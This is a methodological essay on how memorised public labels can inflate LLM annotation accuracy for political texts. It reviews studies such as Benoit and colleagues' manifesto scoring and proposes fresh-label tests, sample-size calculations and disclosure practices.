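If a model scores lower on new texts than on old ones with public labels, memorisation is one possible reason. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) made this comparison in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* to check for memorisation. They had ChatGPT decide whether tweets were about content moderation. It agreed with trained coders on 70% of tweets from January 2020 to April 2021 but only 59% of tweets from January 2023. With 2,382 older tweets and a few hundred newer ones, the difference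 is unlikely to be due to chance.

They attribute the 11-point drop to a new topic. Many of the 2023 tweets were about the suspension of particular users, and the prompt gave no examples of how to treat them. The dates support this explanation to some extent, because the labels for the older tweets came from a study published in 2022, after the model's pretraining data ended. ChatGPT had therefore probably not trained on those labels either. A drop of this size can evidently occur without any memorised labels, although exposure to the older tweets themselves might have helped the model label them.

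A better-controlled version would have the same people code both groups. Suppose a model's training data end in mid-2025. The researcher draws some quasi-sentences from manifestos whose codes were public well before then, and others from manifestos that the same parties published later. Coders who haven't seen the published codes label all of them in random order, and the model codes them using the same prompt throughout, with web search off.

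To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two accuracies, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% level, the researcher needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

texts in each group. For 80% against 70%, this is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 = 290. Smaller differences take many more texts. The third column below uses the recall formula to show what share of the labels the model would have to recall, if recall were always right and explained the whole difference.

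| Accuracy on old texts | Accuracy on new texts | Share of labels recalled | Texts needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 50% | 80 |
| 80% | 70% | 33% | 290 |
| 80% | 75% | 20% | 1,090 |
| 80% | 77% | 13% | 2,940 |

A comparison with 290 texts per group can therefore detect heavy contamination but not the modest amount that is more likely for the Manifesto Project's codes. Detecting the two-point gain in the earlier example, where a model recalled 5% of the codes, would take more than 7,000 texts per group. Finding no difference with 290 texts per group wouldn't rule out contamination, because even if the model scored 75% on both groups, the 95% confidence interval would include a difference of seven points in either direction.

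The calculation also assumes that the texts are independent, but sentences from one manifesto tend to be similar. If each group had 29 sentences from each of ten manifestos, with a correlation of 0.05 between the model's results on sentences from the same manifesto, the researcher would need 1 + 28 × 0.05 = 2.4 times as many sentences, or about 700 per group. Taking a few sentences from each of many manifestos would require fewer sentences in total, though few manifestos may be available soon after the cut-off.

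### Why the new texts might be harder

The new sentences may be more ambiguous than the old ones. A validator can check this by measuring agreement between the human coders, which should also fall if the new sentences are harder. If two coders agree on 78% of the old sentences and 72% of the new ones, a good part of a ten-point drop in the model's accuracy probably comes from the texts. An archived model whose training ended before either set of sentences appeared is another useful control, since it can't have memorised labels for either.

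The model will also have less information about events after its cut-off. It may fail to identify a new minister, or the nickname of a law that parliament passed last month. Whether this makes the comparison misleading depends on the target corpus. A researcher coding this year's speeches should use the lower accuracy figure, because the same gaps will affect those speeches. For speeches from the 1990s, that figure would be too low.

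A researcher could separate missing background knowledge from missing labels by comparing old texts that have public codes with old texts that don't. The Manifesto Project generally leaves out parties that won no seats, so their manifestos could serve as the second group. These manifestos cover the same elections and events but have no published codes for a model to memorise. The match is imperfect because small parties often have unusual programmes and the model may have seen less writing about them.

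Different coders can also create a difference. If the old labels come from someone who used an earlier edition of the codebook, a model could match them more or less often for reasons unrelated to memorisation. This is the main reason to recode the old texts instead of relying on their published labels.

The researcher should keep the published codes and score the model against both the published and the new codes. Suppose a model recalls the published codes for a third of the texts and codes the rest itself, matching either set 70% of the time. Suppose also that the published codes match the new ones 70% of the time. The model then scores 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.7 = 80% against the published codes. Against the new codes it scores 70%, the same as on the new texts, because the codes it recalls match the new codes no more often than its own coding does. A researcher who had discarded the published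 codes would therefore see no sign of memorisation.

Scoring the same texts against both sets of labels also keeps the texts' difficulty, their topics and the model's background knowledge constant, so only the labels differ. If the new coders are at least as careful as the original one, a model without memorised labels should match the new codes at least as well as the published ones. A clearly better match with the published codes would be a reason to suspect memorisation.

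### Keeping the labels private

Fresh labels can leak before the validation is over. The model needs the texts and the codebook but not the reference labels, because the researcher can compare its output with them on a local computer. Labels usually reach a provider in other ways. For example, a researcher may put coded examples in the prompt, or paste the model's mistakes and the correct labels into a chat to ask what went wrong. An AI assistant that writes the analysis script may also read every file in the project folder, which sends any labels there to its provider.

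The simplest precaution is to set aside some coded texts for examples and error analysis, and exclude them from the final score. Pangakis and Wolken put some of GPT-4's errors into its prompts as examples, but took those errors from 250 texts reserved for that purpose and measured the final performance on 1,000 others.

Some providers promise not to store what users submit, or not to train on it, but the terms vary between services and can change. Researchers who run a model on their own computers do not have to rely on such promises, which is one reason *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* recommends local open-weight models for personal data.

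Keeping labels secret is harder to reconcile with publishing a study. Other researchers need the labels to check the coding and repeat the analysis, so good practice, and often a journal's rules, call for sharing them. Gilardi and colleagues put their replication materials on Dataverse, and McLaren and colleagues share their human annotations, including those for the European Parliament sentences. Once labels are public, they no longer count as unseen for any model trained afterwards.

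As with the sentences that Halterman and Keith released, publishing the labels once the validation is complete doesn't affect the original study, provided that the provider doesn't replace the model under the same name in the meantime. But if someone later repeats the study with a newer model and gets a higher score, the improvement could come from better coding or from the released labels. McLaren and colleagues used only open-weight models, so others can at least rerun the same models on the same labels and get a comparable result.

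One compromise is for the researcher to give reviewers the labels at once but release them to the public a year or two later, clearly stating the release date so that validators know which models could have trained on the labels. Another is to release most of the labels and keep back a random part for testing future models. Someone then has to look after the withheld labels and give other researchers a way to use them, or nobody can check their quality.

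Encryption lets a researcher share everything immediately. If the labels are in an encrypted file and the password is in the accompanying instructions, anyone can open the file, but a crawler collects only unreadable data. The protection ends when someone posts an unencrypted copy. It is also weaker against a model that can browse the web and run programs, which could read the instructions and open the file itself.

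It may also help to publish labels separately from the texts. Le Mens and Gallego did something similar in another part of their study because Twitter's terms didn't allow them to repost senators' tweets. They shared the tweets' identification numbers, which anyone with access to Twitter's data service could use to download the texts. A file that pairs such numbers with labels gives a model little to memorise because the labels don't appear next to the texts. However, replicators can't recover a tweet once its author has deleted it.

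## Who must show that a validation is sound, and what counts as enough?

Törnberg ends a warning about contamination with a rule for researchers who validate with public labels: "the burden of evidence is on the validator". Törnberg does not argue for the rule or indicate how much evidence is enough.

### Why the burden falls on the validator

The validator must show that a validation is sound, because the validator is making the claim. A paper that reports 80% accuracy on manifestos encourages other researchers to use the same model on speeches or coalition agreements, and they will often cite the figure instead of checking it. If memorised labels have inflated the figure, the error spreads to their results.

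The validator can also settle the question with less work than anyone else. They already have the texts, the codebook and the prompt, so they would only need to code a few hundred new texts. A sceptical reader would have to rebuild the project first.

Validators are still responsible for addressing possible exposure when they use a closed model, even though only the developer can inspect its training data. They chose both the model and the public labels, and changing either choice would have removed much of the doubt. Sui and colleagues ran their main experiments on OLMo-2 because its training data are public and they knew of no reliable way to detect exposure in other models. Benoit and colleagues left out fully open models because they are much less powerful and cover fewer languages. That was reasonable for a study in 21 languages, but it gave up the most direct check on exposure, so they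 had to rely on other evidence.

### Why the burden can't be proof

Taken literally, the rule could be impossible to satisfy. If the training data are secret, no test can show that a model never trained on a particular file, so a reviewer could reject any validation on public labels by saying that the model might have memorised them.

The risk may also be small. Törnberg thinks people often overstate it, and the indirect evidence on the Manifesto Project's sentence-level codes mostly suggests there was no large-scale memorisation. Requiring fresh labels for every study could cost a lot of money and remove an error of only a point or two.

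Based on correspondence with a member of the Manifesto Project's steering committee, Benoit and colleagues report that coding one manifesto takes about 20 hours and costs about €150, and that a new coder may need up to eight hours of training. They put the cost of coding all 235 manifestos by hand at about $96,000, compared with $1,100 for the LLMs.

A validation sample can be much smaller. If a manifesto has 1,000 quasi-sentences, one coder should be able to code 250 of them in about five hours. Finding coders may be harder than paying them, since a study in 21 languages needs people who can between them read all 21. Junior researchers without much funding would struggle most, and they are the researchers Benoit and colleagues particularly hope LLMs will help.

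These are good reasons not to demand proof that a model never trained on the labels, but they don't justify demanding nothing. The validator can instead show that the conclusion would survive a plausible amount of recall. Suppose that a study needs an accuracy of at least t on new texts, and the model scores S on public labels. By the recall formula, its real accuracy falls below t only if the share of labels it recalls and uses is greater than

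m* = (S − t) / (1 − t).

If the study needs 70% and the model scores 80%, m* is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. If the model scores 72%, m* is 7%. For the Manifesto Project's sentence-level codes, recall of 33% would be surprising, but nobody could confidently rule out 7%. A validator whose model only just passes therefore needs much better evidence than one whose model passes easily. m* is only a rough guide, because it rests on the recall formula's simplifying assumptions.

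### How well did Benoit and colleagues meet the burden?

Benoit and colleagues address contamination at unusual length. They had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each write a short English summary of what a manifesto says about an issue. Each model then scored all three summaries on a seven-point scale, once without examples and once with three. The final score is the average of up to 18 scores. They compared these averages with expert surveys from 1989 to 2019, and with scales built from the Manifesto Project's codes:

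| Issue | LLMs and experts | Two halves of the same expert panel | LLMs and manifesto codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and spending | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Social policy | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Immigration | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| European Union | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Environment | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Decentralisation | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.49 |

The middle column shows the correlation between the average scores of two random halves of one survey's expert panel. An accurate measure can exceed this figure, because the average of a whole panel contains less random error than the average of half, so it is not the upper bound that Benoit and colleagues take it to be. If the halves correlate at r, an error-free measure would correlate with the full panel at √(2r / (1 + r)), which is 0.97 for r = 0.88. The LLMs' 0.92 on social policy is therefore not suspicious. A model that copied the published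 averages would get close to 1, so these results make wholesale copying unlikely.

Party reputation is harder to rule out because the experts relied on it too. They rated parties using everything they knew about them, and nobody directed them to the manifestos.

Benoit and colleagues point out that the models can't have trained on the summaries, which didn't exist before the study. But the models wrote those summaries from manifestos that were already public and usually name the party. Benoit and colleagues also state that the models have no access to the expert survey datasets, but they support this only with an answer from Gemini, and the surveys are public. The study's seven-point scale differs from the surveys' 11- and 20-point scales, although a model that had memorised an 8 out of 10 could easily convert it to a 6 out of 7.

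A party's reputation could influence the scores through the summaries. When a manifesto didn't mention an issue, GPT-4o tended to infer the party's position from its general ideology, whereas Claude and Gemini more often just reported that the issue was missing. On decentralisation, only 1% of the scores based on GPT-4o's summaries were missing, compared with 20% for Claude's. The scores based on GPT-4o's summaries also agreed less with the experts, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.29, compared with 0.41 to 0.50 for Claude's. If GPT-4o had filled the gaps with memorised scores from the expert surveys, agreement should have been better, so its inferences probably didn't come from those scores, though they may still have come from reputation.

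The models' results were weak on decentralisation, and Benoit and colleagues argue that models reproducing the surveys would have done well on all six issues. This is a good argument against copying, because a model that had memorised a party's row in the survey data would probably have memorised the decentralisation score too. It is a weaker argument against the possibility that the models relied on parties' reputations. People write much more about where parties stand on taxes, immigration and Europe than on regional government, so a model relying on reputation would also do worst on decentralisation.

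The spread of the scores is better evidence. Experts placed parties everywhere from strongly for decentralisation to strongly against it, but almost no manifesto opposes it. The LLMs' scores clustered on the favourable side, as one would expect if they were based on the manifestos. Scores based on the parties' reputations should have been more spread out. On the environment, the LLMs' scores also clustered on the favourable side, yet they ranked parties much more like the experts did (0.82) than like the manifesto codes did (0.45). That gap may be due to noise in the codes or to the models' use of party reputations.

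**Removing party names.** As a further check, Benoit and colleagues removed party names from GPT-4o's summaries and had GPT-4o score them again. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99 over 2,298 pairs. But only 1,412 of the 2,892 summaries contained a name to remove, so at least 886 of the pairs compare scores for identical texts. These pairs inflate the correlation, but if identical texts always got identical scores and the altered and unaltered summaries were otherwise similar, the correlation for the altered summaries would still be about 0.97 or 0.98.

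The bigger problem is that the party names were removed only after GPT-4o had summarised the manifestos. If GPT-4o used a party's reputation when writing the summary, that information was already in the text, and the score would stay the same with or without the name. The test is good evidence that the name made little difference to the scoring, but it doesn't cover the summarising stage. It also left in other clues, such as the country. Removing names from the manifestos before summarising them would have been a much stronger test.

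A model's answers about what it remembers are weak evidence for or against memorisation. When Benoit and colleagues asked the models about the Chapel Hill survey, only Gemini's answer was that it would not recall specific scores. That answer came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the study used Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude's answer was that it couldn't be certain, and GPT-4o's was that it couldn't guarantee to suppress what it had learned about well-known parties.

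Nobody had published positions for the 23 coalition agreements on these six scales, so the LLMs could not have copied them. Coalition theory predicts that an agreement's score will fall between those of the member parties. The LLMs' scores did so 64% of the time, compared with 38% for scores from hand-coded sentences. But a model using only the parties' reputations would also place a coalition of a left-wing and a right-wing party in the middle. The same LLMs also scored the parties, so a mistake about a party could affect both its score and the agreement's.

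One of the best arguments that the models weren't relying on memory comes from an appendix on prototypes, though Benoit and colleagues don't use it for this purpose. They had the models score the full texts of 16 manifestos instead of summaries. GPT-4o's correlation with the experts fell from 0.79 to 0.52 and Claude's from 0.67 to 0.59, while Gemini's barely changed (0.76 to 0.75). A full manifesto identifies the party at least as clearly as a summary does, so a model that was mainly recalling the party's position shouldn't have needed the summary. The sample is small, and very long texts may disrupt recall as well as reading, but the result is evidence against the models having relied on parties' reputations or copied memorised scores.

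Benoit and colleagues make a convincing case that the models weren't copying survey scores, but they haven't shown how much the results depend on party reputation. That omission matters little to someone who wants approximate positions for well-known European parties, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to score a new party or an anonymous text.

### What other researchers do

Corti and Siraj (2026), in *How Green Is Your Manifesto?*, could have tested the role of reputation with very little extra work. They had three LLMs score the sentences of 41 manifestos from the 2024 European Parliament election on environmental protection and climate change. For 25 parties, they compared the average scores with the 2024 Chapel Hill survey and found rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.86. Each batch of sentences came with a line giving the party's acronym, country, parliamentary group and identifier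 in the expert survey, although they instructed the models in the prompt not to infer a position from the party's name or group.

Corti and Siraj acknowledge that the models could see the party's identity, although they were told not to use it, and leave a run without the identifying line for later. The models rated parties about three quarters of a point greener than the experts did on a five-point range, so they evidently weren't repeating the experts' scores. But a model could rank the parties correctly from reputation and still rate them all as too green. That run only requires deleting one line and rerunning the program, so readers could reasonably have expected it in the first version.

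*Large Language Model Hacking* selected its 37 annotation tasks partly because their labels were public. The tasks include sentences from the Manifesto Project, but the paper's limitations section doesn't discuss contamination. This omission matters little for the main finding, that LLM labels led to wrong statistical conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models and about half with small ones. Memorised labels would normally make the LLMs look better, so the true error rates are probably at least that high. Contamination could matter more for the paper's comparisons between models, because some may have memorised more labels than others.

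It also reviews 93 papers that test LLMs for annotation or give advice on using them. Of the 85 that recommend LLMs at least under some conditions, 48 disregard validation. Contamination is a secondary concern in a field where so many papers don't ask for any check against human labels.

New material doesn't guarantee a sound validation either. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) introduces ContentBench, a benchmark whose first part consists of 1,000 social media posts about research, written by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Haman kept a post only if those two models and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave it the same label, and then checked every label. The best cheap models agreed with the labels 97% to 99% of the time.

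Since the posts were new, memorised labels can't explain those scores. But the labels record what three strong LLMs agree on, and many of the difficult cases were lost when every post they disagreed on was dropped. Haman therefore describes the scores as agreement with a documented procedure, not as proof that LLMs match trained human coders. The dataset is now public, so later models may train on it.

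Software engineering research has the same problem. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (Williams, Aleti and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 177 papers with LLM experiments from a leading conference in the field. Only 58 discussed contamination, and just three set out specifically to tackle it. The share discussing it rose from 19% in 2023 to 42% in 2025.

Some of the papers mention the risk of contamination but do nothing about it. Others use newer data, alter the test items, remove duplicates or test on several datasets. Williams and colleagues recommend combining such measures and acknowledge that none can eliminate the risk when the training data are unavailable. They also list prompts without examples as a safeguard, but this is much less convincing because a model can recall a label without being shown examples.

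### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the main kinds of evidence roughly from strongest to weakest, according to what each one excludes:

| Evidence | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A good score on fresh human labels for a random sample of the target corpus | Inflation from memorised labels, and differences between corpora | Human coding mistakes and sampling error |
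| A good score on fresh human labels for similar texts | Inflation from memorised labels | Whether the score carries over to the target corpus |
| A search of all the training data that finds no labels | Exposure to labels in the formats searched for | Copies in other formats, and whether the score carries over |
| On old texts, a match with careful new codes at least as good as with the published ones | Heavy reliance on the published codes | Small amounts of recall |
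| Answers that change correctly with the codebook | Memorised labels used directly | Memorised labels matched to the new definitions |
| Scores that stay the same without party names | Reliance on the name at that stage | Other clues, and memory used at an earlier stage |
| A recall test that finds nothing | Recall that this prompt can trigger | Recall during the coding task |
| A registration barrier, or weak results on one issue | Wholesale copying, at most | Partial recall and reputation |
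| The model's denial | Nothing | Everything |

The ranking can change with the circumstances. A thorough search of an open model's training data may be stronger evidence than fresh labels from careless annotators. The ranking is also only about memorisation, so a model can pass every test in the table except the fresh-label ones and still annotate badly.

More weak evidence helps only if it rules out an explanation that the earlier evidence did not. The decentralisation results, the unpublished coalition scores and the new scale all suggest that the model did not copy survey scores, but they do little to rule out the possibility that it relied on reputation.

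### Matching the evidence to the claim

If a researcher uses an LLM to code one corpus, a freshly labelled random sample of that corpus is enough to validate the coding. A smaller sample will do if the researcher only wants a rough first look, for example at which speeches mention housing, and will read the important ones anyway.

The claim that LLMs can replace human coders of political texts needs much more evidence, because it covers languages, periods and kinds of document that no single sample represents, and because other researchers will rely on it when deciding whether to pay for human coding. This evidence should include fresh labels for several kinds of text, with separate results for obscure parties and less common languages. A high score on the Manifesto Project's labels can support the claim but shouldn't be the main evidence.

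A narrower claim can reduce the burden of evidence. "The model reproduces published positions for these 235 manifestos" is true whether the model infers the positions from the text or recalls them from its training data. The difference matters when the same paper recommends the method for texts that nobody has coded, because those texts have no published positions to recall.

### When public labels are still useful

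Public labels are an easy way to reject a poor model. Having seen the labels in training usually raises a model's score, so a model that does badly on labels it may have memorised will probably do no better on new texts. Before rejecting the model, the validator should check whether a long codebook or an awkward answer format caused the low score.

Public labelled datasets are also useful for drafting prompts. A researcher can use public manifestos to check whether a model returns valid categories, confuses two definitions or ignores an exclusion rule, and save the fresh labels for the final test. But a prompt that uses the Manifesto Project's own category numbers may score well because it triggers recall of the published codes, so the highest-scoring prompt isn't necessarily the best.

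Public labels also suit many experiments that compare versions of a prompt, such as those in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*. If a model recalled the same labels under every version, the differences between versions would look smaller, so recall is unlikely to have created those differences unless one version triggered more recall than another.

A model's score on public labels indicates how accurately it will label other texts whose labels were just as likely to be in its training data. This is useful mainly to researchers who want to reproduce an existing dataset, because texts with published labels seldom need coding again.

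### What to disclose

Readers can judge a validation only if they know what the model could have trained on and what it could see in the prompt. A report should therefore state:

- when and where the texts, the labels and the codebook became public, and whether any public file puts the labels next to the texts
- the exact model version, its stated training cut-off, the dates of the runs and whether web search was off
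- everything in the prompt besides the text and the codebook, including party names, countries and dataset identifiers
- the results on public and fresh labels separately, with the number of texts behind each
- every test for memory that the researchers ran, including those that suggested a problem, and how many items each test actually changed
- which corpora, languages and periods the conclusion covers, and which it doesn't

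Benoit and colleagues do well on several of these points. Their appendices give the model versions, the prompts, the full conversations about leakage and the number of summaries from which they removed names. Without that last number, nobody could have worked out how many comparisons involved identical texts.
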